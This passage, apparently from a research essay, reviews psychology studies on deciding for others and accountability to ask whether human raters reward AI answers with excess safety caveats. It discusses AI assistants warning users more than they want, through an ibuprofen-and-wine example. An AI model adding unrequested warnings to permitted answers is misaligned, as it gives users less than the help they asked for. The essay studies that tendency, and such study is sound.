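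All the medical choices were hypothetical, so participants could choose the responsible-looking answer for someone else without consequences. Batteux and colleagues raise this possibility. They found no difference between real and hypothetical choices about money, but the real sums were small, so this is only mildly reassuring. People who choose the same way whether or not a few pounds are at stake might still choose differently if a medical decision were real.

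Another problem is that 11 of the 15 medical results Batteux and colleagues compared concerned someone close to the chooser, such as a relative, a friend or a long-term patient, and only four concerned strangers. They conclude that people take less medical risk for those close to them than for strangers, but their estimates hardly support this. The shift towards caution was 0.260 for close others and 0.319 for strangers. The result for strangers missed statistical significance because it rested on so little data. Its interval ran from 0.776 towards caution to 0.138 towards risk, so people might be much more cautious with a stranger's health than with their own, or slightly less cautious.

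Medical studies also tend to involve serious outcomes. In their paper on large sums, Batteux and colleagues report that people deciding for others are more likely both to choose a treatment that prevents a painful or deadly illness and to refuse one that could kill the patient. In one of their earlier studies, the difference disappeared when the outcomes were small. One glass of wine and an ibuprofen tablet is a small matter for most people, but a rater might treat it as serious if she pictures the 80-year-old with heart failure.

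The meta-analysis also left out advice, which a rater's choice resembles. According to Batteux and colleagues, a 2017 version of the paper by Eriksen and colleagues found no difference between what people decided for themselves and for others when the stakes were large, but did find that people advised others to take less risk in a scenario about jobs. If this is typical, the averages for choices could understate how careful raters are, but one scenario is weak evidence.

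### Professionals deciding for clients and colleagues

Most participants in this research are students or members of the public, with no particular practice in deciding for others. People who do it for a living might behave differently. Mayiwar tested this in four preregistered experiments with 1,337 people in Norway: 271 financial advisers at a trade union, 237 staff of a local government organisation, 239 staff of a large hospital, and 590 employees and leaders from various organisations. Most of the local government and hospital participants were leaders.

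Each participant read a scenario and chose between a safe plan and a risky one, either for themselves or for someone else. The financial advisers chose how to invest a pension, either their own or a client's. In the other experiments, the other person was a colleague. For the local government and hospital staff, the scenario was about layoffs, which were happening around them at the time because of the pandemic. For the mixed group, it was about a salary negotiation. Every participant saw the choice described once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, and rated their preference from 1 (safe plan) to 9 (risky plan).

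Choosing for someone else made hardly any difference. The averages for oneself and for the other person were 3.45 and 3.19 among the financial advisers, 4.51 and 4.49 in local government, 4.28 and 4.27 at the hospital, and 3.47 and 3.42 in the mixed group. None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants were not simply ignoring the details of the scenario, because they took somewhat more risk in all four experiments when the description was about losses.

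These experiments could have missed a small effect. Mayiwar calculated the smallest difference between two groups that each experiment would detect four times out of five. It was d = 0.36 for the advisers, 0.39 for local government, 0.38 for the hospital and 0.25 for the mixed group. The experiments would almost certainly have detected effects of −0.66 to −0.78, the range he cites from Polman and Wu for similar scenarios. But if the true effect were 0.10, even the experiment with 590 people would have detected it less than a quarter of the time.

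A rough combination of the published results from the four experiments gives an average shift of about 0.05 towards caution, with an interval from about 0.06 towards risk to 0.15 towards caution. A general cautious shift as large as the medical one is therefore unlikely in decisions of this kind. A shift of 0.10 is still possible, and Atanasov's average of 0.15 is at the edge of the interval. The combined result is not direct evidence about medical decisions, since even the hospital staff were deciding about jobs, not patients.

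The financial advisers are a partial exception. Besides marking the scale, participants had to pick one of the two plans, and the advisers picked the risky plan less often for clients than for themselves. Mayiwar had not planned to rely on this measure, and the other three experiments showed nothing similar, so the result could be due to chance. But only the advisers were deciding for clients, and the relationship between adviser and client is more like that between rater and user than a relationship between colleagues is.

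Mayiwar suggests that the advisers' training may explain the result, because it teaches them to be careful and deliberate with other people's money. He cites a similar 1990 study by Roszkowski and Snelbecker, which found that financial professionals invested more conservatively for clients than for themselves. A rater with a page of instructions about harmful answers has had some training too. If training made the advisers careful, she might prefer the long ibuprofen answer because of her own training, even if choosing for a stranger had no effect on her by itself.

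## When does deciding for others make people more cautious, and why?

People who choose for someone else tend to be more careful about medicine, bolder about romance and much the same about money. A general wish to protect others wouldn't produce that pattern, so psychologists have looked for something that could push choices in either direction. Three ideas seem most relevant to a rater: people may choose for others whatever their social group approves of, they may feel another person's risks less strongly than their own, or they may concentrate on the one consideration that seems most important. These ideas lead to different expectations about the two ibuprofen answers. For example, if a rater feels the user's risks less strongly than he does, she may well like warnings less than he does, whereas the proposed explanation requires her to like them more.

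### Choosing what other people approve of

According to Stone and Allgaier's *social values theory* (2008), people choosing for themselves consider many things, such as how much trouble each option involves, how frightened they are and what others would think. When they choose for someone else, they mostly skip this weighing and pick the option their social group would approve of. They may sincerely believe that this option is best for the recipient, even though it reflects the group's values rather than the recipient's.

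The theory fitted earlier findings on romance and money. Stone and Allgaier found that their participants valued risk-taking in minor romantic decisions, where people take more risks for others than for themselves. Participants did not value it in decisions about money or in more serious decisions about relationships, where most experiments had found no difference between choosing for others and choosing for oneself. But the theory also implies that people should be *more* cautious for others than for themselves wherever the norm favours caution, and none of these cases tested that.

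Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*, looked for such a case in physical safety. They measured the norm first so that they couldn't invent one afterwards to fit the results. They gave 309 students 31 short dilemmas, each with a risky option and a safer one. The students said which option was closer to what they would really do, which was closer to what their "ideal self" would do, and how much their social group would approve of each. In the safety dilemmas, they picked the risky option 43% of the time for their actual selves and 30% for their ideal selves. In the romantic dilemmas, the figures were 34% and 63%. The approval ratings showed the same pattern, so the students seemed to admire caution in safety decisions but risk-taking in romantic ones.

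The researchers then kept eight safety dilemmas and four romantic ones with a fairly clear norm, and gave them to 270 other students. Some chose for themselves. Others wrote down the name of a friend with similar values, imagined that the friend had asked them to decide, and chose for the friend. Students took the risky option less often for the friend than for themselves in the safety dilemmas (18.0% versus 30.5%), but more often in the romantic ones (77.2% versus 54.9%).

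Three of the safety dilemmas involved pills, which makes them a little closer to the ibuprofen question. About 41% of students would take caffeine pills to keep studying, but only 27% would have a friend take them. For diet pills, the figures were 24% and 11%. For Ritalin-like pills, they were 38% and 32%, a difference that could easily be chance. The largest gap was for a plane seat next to a passenger with flu: 49% would stay in the seat themselves, but only 16% would have a friend stay in it.

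Across the eight safety dilemmas, the difference works out at about two-thirds of a standard deviation, more than twice the average medical effect in the meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues. Some of that is probably because Stone and colleagues deliberately picked dilemmas with a strong norm. They don't claim that people are always more careful with a friend's safety than with their own. Among dilemmas of the same type, those with a stronger norm tended to show a larger self-other difference (a correlation of 0.69), although this is based on only twelve dilemmas.

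The students seem to have expected their friends to take the same risks as they did, but chosen differently for them anyway. Stone and colleagues asked a separate group to predict what a friend would do. This group predicted that the friend would take the risky option 32.4% of the time in the safety dilemmas and 53.1% in the romantic ones, almost exactly the rates at which students chose it for themselves. So when students chose the safer option for a friend, they don't seem to have been respecting the wishes of someone they mistakenly thought was timid.

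A second experiment found a wider mismatch. The researchers asked 312 students about wearing a mask during a bird flu outbreak, staying away from home after a radioactive bomb, and washing their hands in flu season. Half decided for themselves and then for a friend, and half predicted what they and a friend would do. Those who decided were more cautious for the friend than for themselves, but those who predicted expected the friend to be *less* cautious than they would be. Stone and colleagues mention a similar result by Garcia-Retamero and Galesic, in which doctors chose more cautiously for their next patients than for themselves but overestimated how much risk those patients would take.

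Petrova, Garcia-Retamero and van der Pligt (2016), in *What Factors Moderate Self-Other Discrepancies in Decision Making?*, asked young adults whether to buy a vaccine against a sexually transmitted virus, either for themselves or for another person. Some participants knew that the other person's preferences agreed with social norms about risk, and others knew that they went against those norms. When the preferences agreed with the norm, participants' choices for the other person differed a good deal from their choices for themselves, in the direction of the norm. When the preferences went against the norm, participants still followed the norm. Participants who were more empathetic or less comfortable with numbers paid more attention to what the recipient wanted.

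If raters behave like this, telling them that the man with the headache dislikes warnings might not change their choices much. Petrova and colleagues also found larger self-other differences among participants whose own attitude to risk went against the norm. A rater who would take the tablet herself without hesitating could therefore still think the man should see a doctor first.

According to social values theory, the rater should prefer the long ibuprofen answer if people around her approve of being careful with alcohol and medicines. She should not prefer caution on every subject, though. If a user asks whether to tell a friend that he is in love with her, the theory suggests that the rater would pick the answer that encourages him, even if he would rather read one that tells him to wait. The theory therefore explains complaints that assistants warn too much about medicine or safety better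 than complaints that they warn too much about everything.

The theory doesn't show that norms about the user's conduct also apply to the assistant's. Stone and colleagues measured what students thought of taking caffeine pills, not what they thought of lecturing others about them. A rater may believe both that a sensible person checks with his doctor and that a good answer doesn't nag or patronise, and it isn't obvious which norm she would follow.

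It is also not certain why people would follow a norm when deciding for someone else. Stone and colleagues suggest that it protects them from guilt or blame if things go badly, much as a baseball manager avoids criticism by playing by the book. They also point out that in all their dilemmas the friend had asked for the decision. Someone who asks what to do may half know what he ought to do and want support in doing it, and the person he asks may respond by voicing the conventional view. The man with the headache also asked a question, but he asked the assistant and doesn't know the rater exists.

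### Feeling someone else's risk less

The second idea draws on the *risk-as-feelings* account, which holds that someone deciding whether to gamble his own money is guided partly by dread or excitement, not just by calculation. Those feelings are weaker when he decides for another person, especially a stranger, so his choices should move towards risk neutrality, which means judging a gamble only by its average payoff.

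In *Risk preferences in surrogate decision making* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2017), participants chose between sure and risky options for themselves, for a friend and for another participant who was a stranger. Their choices for the stranger were closer to risk neutrality than their choices for themselves or the friend. A rater is a stranger to the user, so her choices for the user should also be closer to risk neutrality.

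Less emotional choices are not necessarily more cautious, which may explain two findings that seem to conflict. The Danish experiment in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* found that people took more risk for others when losses were possible, but the meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues found that people took less risk for others when a choice involved only losses. The conflict mostly disappears when each finding is compared with how people make the same kind of choice for themselves.

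Suppose, as before, that a gain of x pounds has a value of √x to someone, and suppose that losses hurt twice as much, so that losing x pounds has a value of −2√x. Someone offers him a coin toss in which he wins £150 or loses £100. On average he would gain £25, but the value of the toss to him is

½ × √150 − ½ × 2√100 ≈ 6.1 − 10 = −3.9,

so he turns it down. Psychologists call this *loss aversion*. Now suppose that he must either pay £50 or toss a coin to decide whether he pays £100 or nothing. The sure payment has a value of −2√50, or about −14.1, while the toss has a value of −10. This time he gambles, because losing £100 doesn't feel twice as bad as losing £50.

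A person who looked only at the averages would accept the first toss and have no preference in the second case. So if choosing for a stranger weakens the feelings behind these choices, people should take more risk for the stranger in the first case and less in the second. The Danish researchers studied choices like the first case. They interpret loss aversion as an emotional bias and suggest that the emotion is weaker when people choose for others. The pure-loss studies in the meta-analysis resemble the second case.

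Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Decisions for others are less risk-averse in the gain frame*, found this pattern in two experiments in which people chose for themselves, a friend or a stranger. When choosing for others, people were less likely to avoid risk over possible gains, and less likely to seek it over possible losses, than when choosing for themselves.

Other results don't fit, such as the extra caution over gains in *Self other differences in decision making under risk*. The researchers suggest that the chooser's sense of responsibility may cause this caution, which disappeared when both options had uncertain outcomes. People may dislike gambling on someone else's behalf when they could choose a sure thing for him, but mind less when neither option is certain. Neither ibuprofen answer guarantees that the man will come to no harm, so this aversion might not affect the rater at all.

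Mayiwar cites earlier work in which participants reported less emotional arousal when they chose for others. But in his own four experiments, he asked Norwegian professionals and employees how aroused they had felt, how much they had relied on intuition and how carefully they had analysed the problem, and those who had chosen for a client or colleague gave much the same answers as those who had chosen for themselves. Questionnaires can miss feelings that people don't notice, but if the distance involved in choosing for someone else reliably made people less emotional and more analytical, we would expect some sign of it among more than 1,300 participants.

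### A warning as a kind of insurance

The coin tosses above involve even odds, whereas a safety caveat concerns harm that will almost certainly not happen. The difference matters under *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk, which holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. *On prospect theory, making choices for others, and the affective psychology of risk* (Sun, Polman and Zhang, 2021) describes the resulting fourfold pattern. People seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, which helps to explain why they buy lottery tickets and gamble to escape a probable loss. They avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, which helps to explain why they buy insurance.

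If the long ibuprofen answer is like insurance, the same habit could make it attractive. Let c be the cost of the warning, L the badness of the harm, and p the probability that the warning prevents it. Judged by averages, the warning is worthwhile if

p × L > c.

Someone who overweights small probabilities replaces p with a larger number, w(p), and wants the warning if

w(p) × L > c.

Suppose the harm is 500 times as bad as reading the warning, and the warning prevents it once in every 1,000 cases. On average, the warning's benefit is half the burden of reading it, so it isn't worth having. But if a chance of 1 in 1,000 feels to the man like 1 in 200, the benefit seems two and a half times the burden, and he wants the warning.

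Suppose a rater who feels the man's risks less strongly than he does compares the same two answers. If her judgement is closer to the averages, she sees that the warning's drawbacks outweigh its benefits and chooses the short answer. The man wants the warning, so an assistant trained on her choices would warn *less* than users want. The numbers are invented, but the direction of the difference doesn't depend on them. Whenever people want warnings because they fear a rare harm, someone who feels less of that fear should want them less.

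This also means the extra caution over pure losses supports the proposed explanation less than it might seem to. If that caution arises because people choosing for themselves gamble to avoid a likely loss or an even chance of one, we can infer little from it about rare losses, where people choosing for themselves are already cautious.

Sun and colleagues tested the fourfold pattern in three experiments on choices for others. The shape of the pattern reversed, whereas it would only have weakened if people had simply moved towards neutrality. They attribute the change to people feeling different emotions when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves. If the reversal holds for the rare losses that warnings are about, people may accept small risks for a stranger that they would pay to avoid themselves. A rater would then like the caveat even less than the simple version of the theory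 predicts.

Demnitz's road-salting experiment points the same way, since participants took that precaution less readily for a stranger than for themselves.

However, two of the dilemmas used by Stone and colleagues were almost literally about insurance, and in both the students leaned towards more caution for a friend than for themselves. Fourteen per cent would leave a broken smoke detector unreplaced when deciding for themselves, compared with 9% when deciding for a friend. For going without a burglar alarm, the figures were 27% and 21%. Neither difference is statistically significant, and they were among the smallest in the experiment. Perhaps the norm of being careful with other people's safety made students more cautious for a friend while a weaker dread of fire made them less so, but groups of about 90 students are too small to show that.

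Stone and colleagues think their results count against the risk-as-feelings account more generally. In one dilemma, 23% of students would put up an overly heavy shelf themselves, but only 11% would have a friend do it. The researchers argue that if people feared a falling shelf more for themselves than for a friend, they should have been more careful with their own shelf. The romantic dilemmas fit the account, since fear of rejection could hold people back in their own lives, but the safety dilemmas show the opposite of what it predicts.

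A defender of the account could reply that other feelings besides fear are involved. Someone who wants a shelf up this afternoon is impatient, and someone settling into a plane seat is reluctant to get up and look for the flight attendant. If distance weakens those feelings too, people might choose more carefully for a friend because they don't share the friend's impatience. The same reasoning could apply to the man with the headache. His head hurts, it is late, and ringing a doctor seems ridiculous to him. The rater feels none of this, so she sees almost no downside to the warning.

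That version of the account would support the proposed explanation. But it could fit almost any result, because one can always decide afterwards that fear was stronger in one case and impatience in another. To test it properly, someone would have to measure both feelings in advance, as Stone and colleagues did with norms. For an ordinary headache and one glass of wine, impatience seems likely to be stronger than fear. Fear could easily be stronger for a user who has just found a lump and asks what it might be, and he might want a more cautious answer than a detached rater would.

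### Choosing and advising

Kray and Gonzalez offered a different idea in a 1999 paper subtitled "I'll do this, you do that". People choosing for themselves spread their attention over several features of the options, but when they advise someone else, they put more weight on the most important one. A woman choosing a job for herself might consider the work, the pay and the commute, but advise a friend to take whichever job has the most interesting work. Stone and Allgaier built social values theory partly on this research.

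A small calculation shows how this could separate a rater from a user even if they agree about everything else. Suppose that both give the two ibuprofen answers the same marks out of ten:

- The long answer gets 9 for safety, 5 for brevity and 4 for reassurance.
- The short answer gets 7 for safety, 9 for brevity and 7 for reassurance.

The man gives safety a weight of 0.4 and the other two features 0.3 each. For him, the long answer scores 6.3 and the short one 7.6, so he prefers the short one. The rater gives safety a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. For her, the long answer scores 8.1 and the short one 7.2. Both regard safety as the most important feature. She prefers the long answer because she pays less attention to the other two features, not because she is more frightened than he is.

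A large study of medical choices is at least consistent with this. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked 2,399 people from a demographically varied internet sample to imagine being either a patient, a doctor treating one patient, a medical director writing guidelines for many patients, or a parent deciding for a child. Everyone considered a vaccine against a deadly flu and chemotherapy for a slow-growing cancer. According to Scientific American, the flu carried a 10% risk of death and the vaccine a 5% risk.

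In terms of survival alone, the vaccine is clearly better. But many people hesitate to take an action that might kill someone, even when doing nothing is more dangerous, which psychologists call *omission bias*. The participants were less prone to it when they imagined being responsible for somebody else:

| Imagined role | Chose the vaccine | Chose chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | 48% | 60% |
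| Parent | 57% | 72% |
| Doctor | 73% | 68% |
| Medical director | 63% | 68% |

By the conversion used earlier, the difference between doctor and patient is about 0.6 standard deviations for the vaccine and 0.2 for chemotherapy. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues suggest that some roles encourage people to think about the "big picture", which is close to concentrating on the feature that matters most. The medical director's role is perhaps the closest to a rater's, because a rater's choice may affect the answers given to many people she will never meet. For the vaccine, participants in that role differed from those in the patient role by 15 percentage points, compared with 25 for the doctor role.

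The study also fits poorly with the idea that people feel less when they decide for others. Participants who imagined being a doctor, a director or a parent reported stronger emotional reactions than those who imagined being a patient. Participants with stronger reactions, whatever their role, were also somewhat more likely to choose the treatment. Responsibility for someone else's life may be more upsetting than imagining that one is ill. It is less clear that a rater comparing two answers about ibuprofen would have a similar emotional reaction.

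Most of these participants had presumably never treated a patient, and they may have acted out their idea of how a good doctor behaves. If so, they were following a norm, which supports social values theory at least as much as the idea about advice. But real doctors show a similar difference. *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves* (Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher, 2011) surveyed two representative samples of American primary care physicians, who considered either their own treatment or a patient's.

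One of their scenarios involved bird flu and a treatment that would halve the rate of adverse events but kill 1% of patients and permanently paralyse another 4%. Sleep Review's *Making a recommendation changes how doctors think about medical choices* reports that 62.9% of the doctors would forgo the treatment themselves, but only 48.5% would recommend that a patient forgo it. The difference is about 0.32 standard deviations, close to the medical average in the meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues, although that meta-analysis left out advice.

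These doctors and imaginary doctors were not becoming cautious in every sense, though, because they moved towards a treatment that reduced the larger danger but could itself kill or paralyse the patient. Someone who only wanted to avoid causing harm would have done nothing. A rater who thinks like these doctors should ask how much harm the warning would prevent. It would prevent very little for a healthy man who has had one glass of wine, but for an 80-year-old with heart failure, the same warning could be the most useful part of the answer. So a concern with the big picture would lead her to the long answer only if she had a vulnerable reader in mind or treated any gain in safety as more important than brevity.

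The effect also depends on which feature the rater considers most important. For a medical question, that could be safety or accuracy, and accuracy would not favour either ibuprofen answer, since both give the man the same facts. For a question about a spreadsheet formula, it is presumably whether the formula works, and concentrating on that might make a rater less interested in a warning about backing up the file. On this theory, raters would favour caveats more than users do only when the raters see avoiding harm as the main purpose of the answer.

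The available evidence makes it hard to tell the effects of advice from the effects of norms. Both could explain the vaccine study by Petrova and colleagues, in which participants followed the norm and bought the vaccine against the recipient's wishes. An adviser who thought that health mattered most would have done the same. An experiment could separate the two ideas with questions in which people agree about which feature matters most but have no norm about which option to choose.

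Under either of these two theories, a rater could favour the medical warning more than the man does, whereas weaker fear of a rare harm would make her favour it less. The proposed explanation may therefore depend less on which of the two is right than on whether weaker feelings are the better account.

| Theory | Prediction for safety caveats | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| People choose for others what their group approves of | Raters like caveats more than users do on health and safety, but not on subjects where people admire boldness | Fairly good for choices about safety and vaccination, though the choices were imaginary and often for friends. Whether people approve of warnings in AI answers is a separate question. |
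| People feel another person's fear of rare harm less | Raters like caveats less than users do | Mixed. Several gambling experiments fit, but most safety and medical results go the other way. |
| People feel all of another person's emotions less, including impatience | Raters like caveats more where the user is mainly impatient, and less where he is mainly afraid | Weak, because the theory can fit most results after the fact. |
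| Advisers concentrate on the most important feature | Raters like caveats more where they see avoiding harm as the main purpose of the answer | Moderate for medical treatment, including one survey of real doctors, but hard to separate from the effect of norms. |

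## Does being held accountable make people more cautious?

Accountability can change how someone chooses even when the choice affects nobody else. A student who expects an interview about her bets may bet differently, although the money is her own. So if accountability makes people cautious, a rater who thinks someone might look at her work could favour the long ibuprofen answer without thinking about the man with the headache.

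But accountability doesn't seem to have a single effect. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed many experiments and asked when accountability reduces biases in judgement, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. The effect depends largely on what people know about their audience and on what that audience will judge.

### What the audience thinks and what it judges

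If a person knows what her audience thinks, the easiest course is to agree with it. In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, staff from several agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. The study reports that accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. A rater who believes that her reviewer likes warnings might reward them for the same reason, whatever she thinks of them herself.

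Someone who doesn't know her audience's views can't do this. Vieider (2008), in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, summarises earlier experiments in which people in this position usually thought harder and tried to anticipate criticism. If more thought could lead them to a right answer, they tended to make fewer mistakes, such as being overconfident. If there was no obvious right answer, they tended to choose whatever was easiest to justify.

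The choice between the two ibuprofen answers is probably of the second kind, because both give the man the same facts. A rater could easily defend the long one by saying that it told him to check with a doctor, but she could also defend the short one by saying that it answered his question without padding. We therefore can't predict which she would choose just from knowing that she has to justify her choice.

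Vieider also lists some biases that accountability can strengthen, and two of them might favour caveats. People dislike options with unknown odds, and more so when they have to explain their choice. A rater doesn't know how likely the man is to come to harm, so she might feel safer with a warning, even though she learns nothing about the odds from it. People also tend to pick a middle option over two extremes. If a rater has to rank a refusal, a plain answer and an answer with a caveat, the one with the caveat is the compromise. This second bias can't apply when she compares only two answers, because there is no middle option.

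It also matters when people find out that they are accountable, because those who find out after choosing can defend their choice but cannot change it.

Psychologists also distinguish *outcome accountability*, where the audience judges the result, from *process accountability*, where it judges how someone reached the decision. A hospital could judge a surgeon by how many of her patients survive or by whether she followed the proper procedure. In theory, process accountability should encourage careful thought, because someone who decides carefully can be judged well even if the result is bad.

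The evidence that being held accountable makes people more cautious is shaky. One paper's finding is stated in its title, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*. In 2021, researchers also failed to reproduce the results of an early study of how to stop people putting more money into failing projects. They made the accountability stronger in their second experiment, according to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, but still did not reproduce the results.

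### Answering for one's own bets

Vieider's own experiment separates accountability from deciding for others, because its 166 participants, recruited at a Rotterdam university, chose only for themselves. He told about half of them that an experimenter would interview them about their choices. The others answered anonymously and dropped their questionnaires into a box. In each group, some participants had a chance of playing one of their choices for real money.

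Participants made the same choice under two descriptions. In the gain frame, they received €20 and chose between another €5 for certain and a 25% chance of another €20. In the loss frame, they received €40 and chose between giving back €15 and a 75% chance of losing €20. In both frames, the safe option left them with €25, and the gamble left them with €40 a quarter of the time and €20 otherwise.

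The accountable participants spent almost seven minutes longer on the questionnaire, and their choices were more consistent. About 38% changed their choice when the description changed, compared with 54% of the anonymous participants. But they were not clearly more cautious, since accountability had no significant overall effect on how often people gambled in either frame. With real money, accountable participants gambled somewhat less in the loss frame, but that difference could be due to chance.

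Vieider next reported, in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion* (2009), that accountability reduced loss aversion, which should, if anything, make people more willing to take a bet that they could either win or lose. However, Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023) failed to find the effect in three experiments. The third closely copied Vieider's materials and procedure, and had almost twice as many participants.

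People who have to explain their own bets seem to take more care over them, at least in Vieider's first experiment, but taking care is different from avoiding risk. A rater who took more care might read both ibuprofen answers twice and still prefer the short one.

### Answering for someone else's money

The clearest test of accountability in choices for others is the investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann (2014), in *Risk taking by agents*. They gave each investor 100 points, worth a cent each, to divide between a safe asset and a risky one. The safe asset paid nothing extra. Each point in the risky asset had a one-in-three chance of earning another 2.5 points and a two-in-three chance of disappearing. The average return on a risky point was therefore

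⅓ × 250% − ⅔ × 100% ≈ 16.7%.

Of the 244 participants, 44 invested for themselves and 100 invested for the other 100. Some of those investing for others had nothing to gain or lose by their choice. Others knew that the recipient could reward them with up to 100 points, either before or after learning how the investment turned out. In both cases, the recipient could see how much they had put at risk.

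Pollmann and colleagues report the average return that each group could expect in the first round. Dividing this by 16.7% gives the number of points that people put at risk:

| Whose money, and who judged the investor | Points put at risk out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The investor's own | 54 |
| Someone else's, with no reward | 70 |
| Someone else's, with a reward before the result was known | 50 |
| Someone else's, with a reward after the result was known | 57 |

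People were bolder with someone else's money than with their own, and the prospect of a reward removed most or all of the extra boldness. But the reward did not make them clearly more cautious than people investing for themselves, since the differences between 50, 54 and 57 could easily be chance. The proposed explanation requires accountability to make raters more cautious than users, which these results don't clearly show.

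The groups then repeated the task, and by the fifth round people investing for others without a reward were no longer bolder than people investing for themselves. Only the group that recipients rewarded before knowing the result stood out. It risked less than people did with their own money, and this time the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

That result is probably the best experimental support for the idea that accountable people are more cautious when deciding for others than for themselves. It comes from the condition that seems most like rating, since a reviewer can see which answer a rater chose but will rarely know what happened to the user. However, the three groups investing for others averaged only about 33 people each, and this was one of several comparisons. By the fifth round, people had also seen several results and, in two of the groups, several rewards,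 which could have influenced their choices.

Pollmann and colleagues suggest that accountability made investors think harder about what the recipient wanted. They cite similar work by Lefebvre and Vieider, in which some decision-makers had incentives to take more risk than was good for the people they represented. Accountability moved their choices back towards what those people would want. If this is how accountability works, its effect on a rater depends on who can reward her. If the man with the headache could reward her, accountability should push her towards the short answer he prefers.

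Eriksen and Kvaløy (2010), in *Myopic Investment Management*, used the same kind of investment task but found that participants took less risk with clients' money than with their own. Accountability may have contributed, because, as Batteux and colleagues note, the recipients received feedback on the choices. Pollmann and colleagues instead suspect the instructions, which told participants that the investor was their client and that their task was to manage the client's money. Pollmann and colleagues had only asked their own participants to invest for another participant. If the wording was responsible, people may become cautious because they think of themselves as professionals looking after a client, even if they don't expect to have to explain their choices.

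In *Third-party decision-making under risk as a function of prior gains and losses*, Losecaat Vermeer, Boksem and Sanfey (2020) varied how much recipients would see of the choices made for them. The 115 students, all women, won or lost €1.20 by trying to press a button after exactly one second, then accepted or declined a coin toss to win or lose about the same amount. They did this 180 times. Some played for themselves. Others played for another participant, who would rate them on either the final balance alone or the balance and every choice. A good rating earned the player an extra euro.

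Students accepted 45% of the gambles when playing for themselves, 50% when playing for someone who would see every choice, and 53% when playing for someone who would see only the balance, but these differences could be due to chance. Losecaat Vermeer and colleagues did find that the groups responded differently to earlier results. Students playing for themselves gambled about 21 percentage points more often after a loss than after a gain. The difference was 14 points when the recipient would see every choice and 8 points when the recipient would see only the balance, so closer scrutiny made their choices more like the ones students made for themselves.

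Students whose every choice was open to inspection also distinguished more sharply between good and bad gambles. They accepted 76% of the gambles with favourable odds and 22% of those with unfavourable odds, compared with 65% and 28% for students playing for themselves. A preference for caution would have lowered both figures, but this pattern is consistent with paying closer attention to the odds.

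Two other experiments found that accountability reduced caution. Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2012), in *Risk-taking for others under accountability*, had participants make choices that affected both themselves and a passive recipient. Requiring them to justify these choices reduced loss aversion. Pollmann and colleagues explain that participants had to meet the recipient and give their reasons in person, and that the requirement had an effect only on bets that could either win or lose. They suggest that loss aversion is hard to justify aloud. It would be awkward to tell someone you turned down a favourable bet on his behalf because losing feels worse than winning feels good.

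In their paper on large sums, Batteux and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that accountability reduces risk-taking for others, but the reported result was the opposite. The failure to replicate Vieider's similar finding is a better reason to doubt that result.

The other experiment is the road-salting task from Demnitz, the gamble that most resembles adding a safety caveat. Half the participants had to justify their decisions. Among those deciding for a stranger, having to do so made people less willing to take the precaution. If raters behaved the same way, checking their work would make them favour warnings less.

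Batteux and colleagues had expected accountability to make people more cautious, but they found too few studies to include it in their meta-analysis, so they could only describe the experiments one by one and draw tentative conclusions. Even with the later studies added, an average would be hard to interpret because the experiments differ so much in what the audience saw and could do about it.

### Responsibility without an audience

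Some caution may come from responsibility alone, the knowledge that one's choice decides what another person gets. In *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking*, pairs of people played a game against other pairs, and one member of each pair chose for both. About two-thirds of participants played the same way for the pair as for themselves alone. Almost 90% of the rest played a less risky strategy for the pair.

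Responsibility could still affect a reward model if it made only a minority of raters more cautious. Suppose two-thirds of raters are unaffected by responsibility and split evenly between the ibuprofen answers. If nine-tenths of the others choose the long answer, it wins about 63% of the comparisons. The average medical effect would produce the same proportion, but here most raters would feel no extra caution.

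Other work suggests that responsibility makes people more cautious about some risks and bolder about others. Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2015), in *Responsibility effects in decision making under risk*, studied people whose choices gave themselves and a recipient the same payoff. Responsibility for the recipient made them more cautious over an even chance of a gain, but slightly bolder over losses. In a second experiment, it made them more cautious about likely gains and bolder about unlikely ones. A rule of being careful with other people's affairs would have made them more cautious in all these cases.

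Responsibility seems to exaggerate the way people choose for themselves, including over losses, where they already tend to seek risk unless the loss is unlikely. If it also exaggerated the usual fear of unlikely losses, people would be keener to buy insurance for someone else than for themselves, and a rater might like warnings more than the user does. But the experiments varied the chances of gains, not losses. Sun and colleagues found that the usual pattern reversed in choices for others, which would suggest the opposite. The findings may conflict because Pahlke and colleagues' participants shared the payoff, so their own hopes and fears were still involved.

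### Avoiding blame is different from avoiding risk

People who choose for others may worry more about being blamed for the outcome than about the outcome itself. *Self other differences in decision making under risk* tests a version of this idea. Someone who picks a sure gain for another person gets credit for it. Someone who picks a sure loss is clearly responsible for it, but someone who gambles and loses can blame bad luck. The researchers therefore expected people to choose sure gains more often for others than for themselves, and sure losses less often.

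The blame that someone can expect from a choice is roughly

chance of a bad result × chance that people hold him responsible for it.

Suppose someone must choose for a friend between two options: the friend pays £50, or a coin toss decides whether the friend pays £100 or nothing. The £50 payment is certain to be a bad outcome, and everyone can see who chose it, so the expected blame is 1 × 1 = 1. The toss goes badly half the time, and if people then hold the chooser responsible half the time, the expected blame is ½ × ½ = ¼. A person who only wants to avoid blame should therefore toss the coin, although it is the riskier option.

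Only the prediction about gains was confirmed, not the prediction that people gamble on losses to avoid blame. The extra caution over gains could come from a fear of blame or from a dislike of gambling with someone else's prospects.

A decision-maker can also be blamed unfairly for a bad result. Pollmann and colleagues cite Baron and Hershey (1988), who found that people rate a decision-maker as more competent when a random draw goes his way. Someone who expects to be judged like this has a reason to avoid options that could fail conspicuously, even if they are better on average. But a safe choice can also look foolish if the audience learns that the risky one would have turned out better.

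### Doctors who fear being sued

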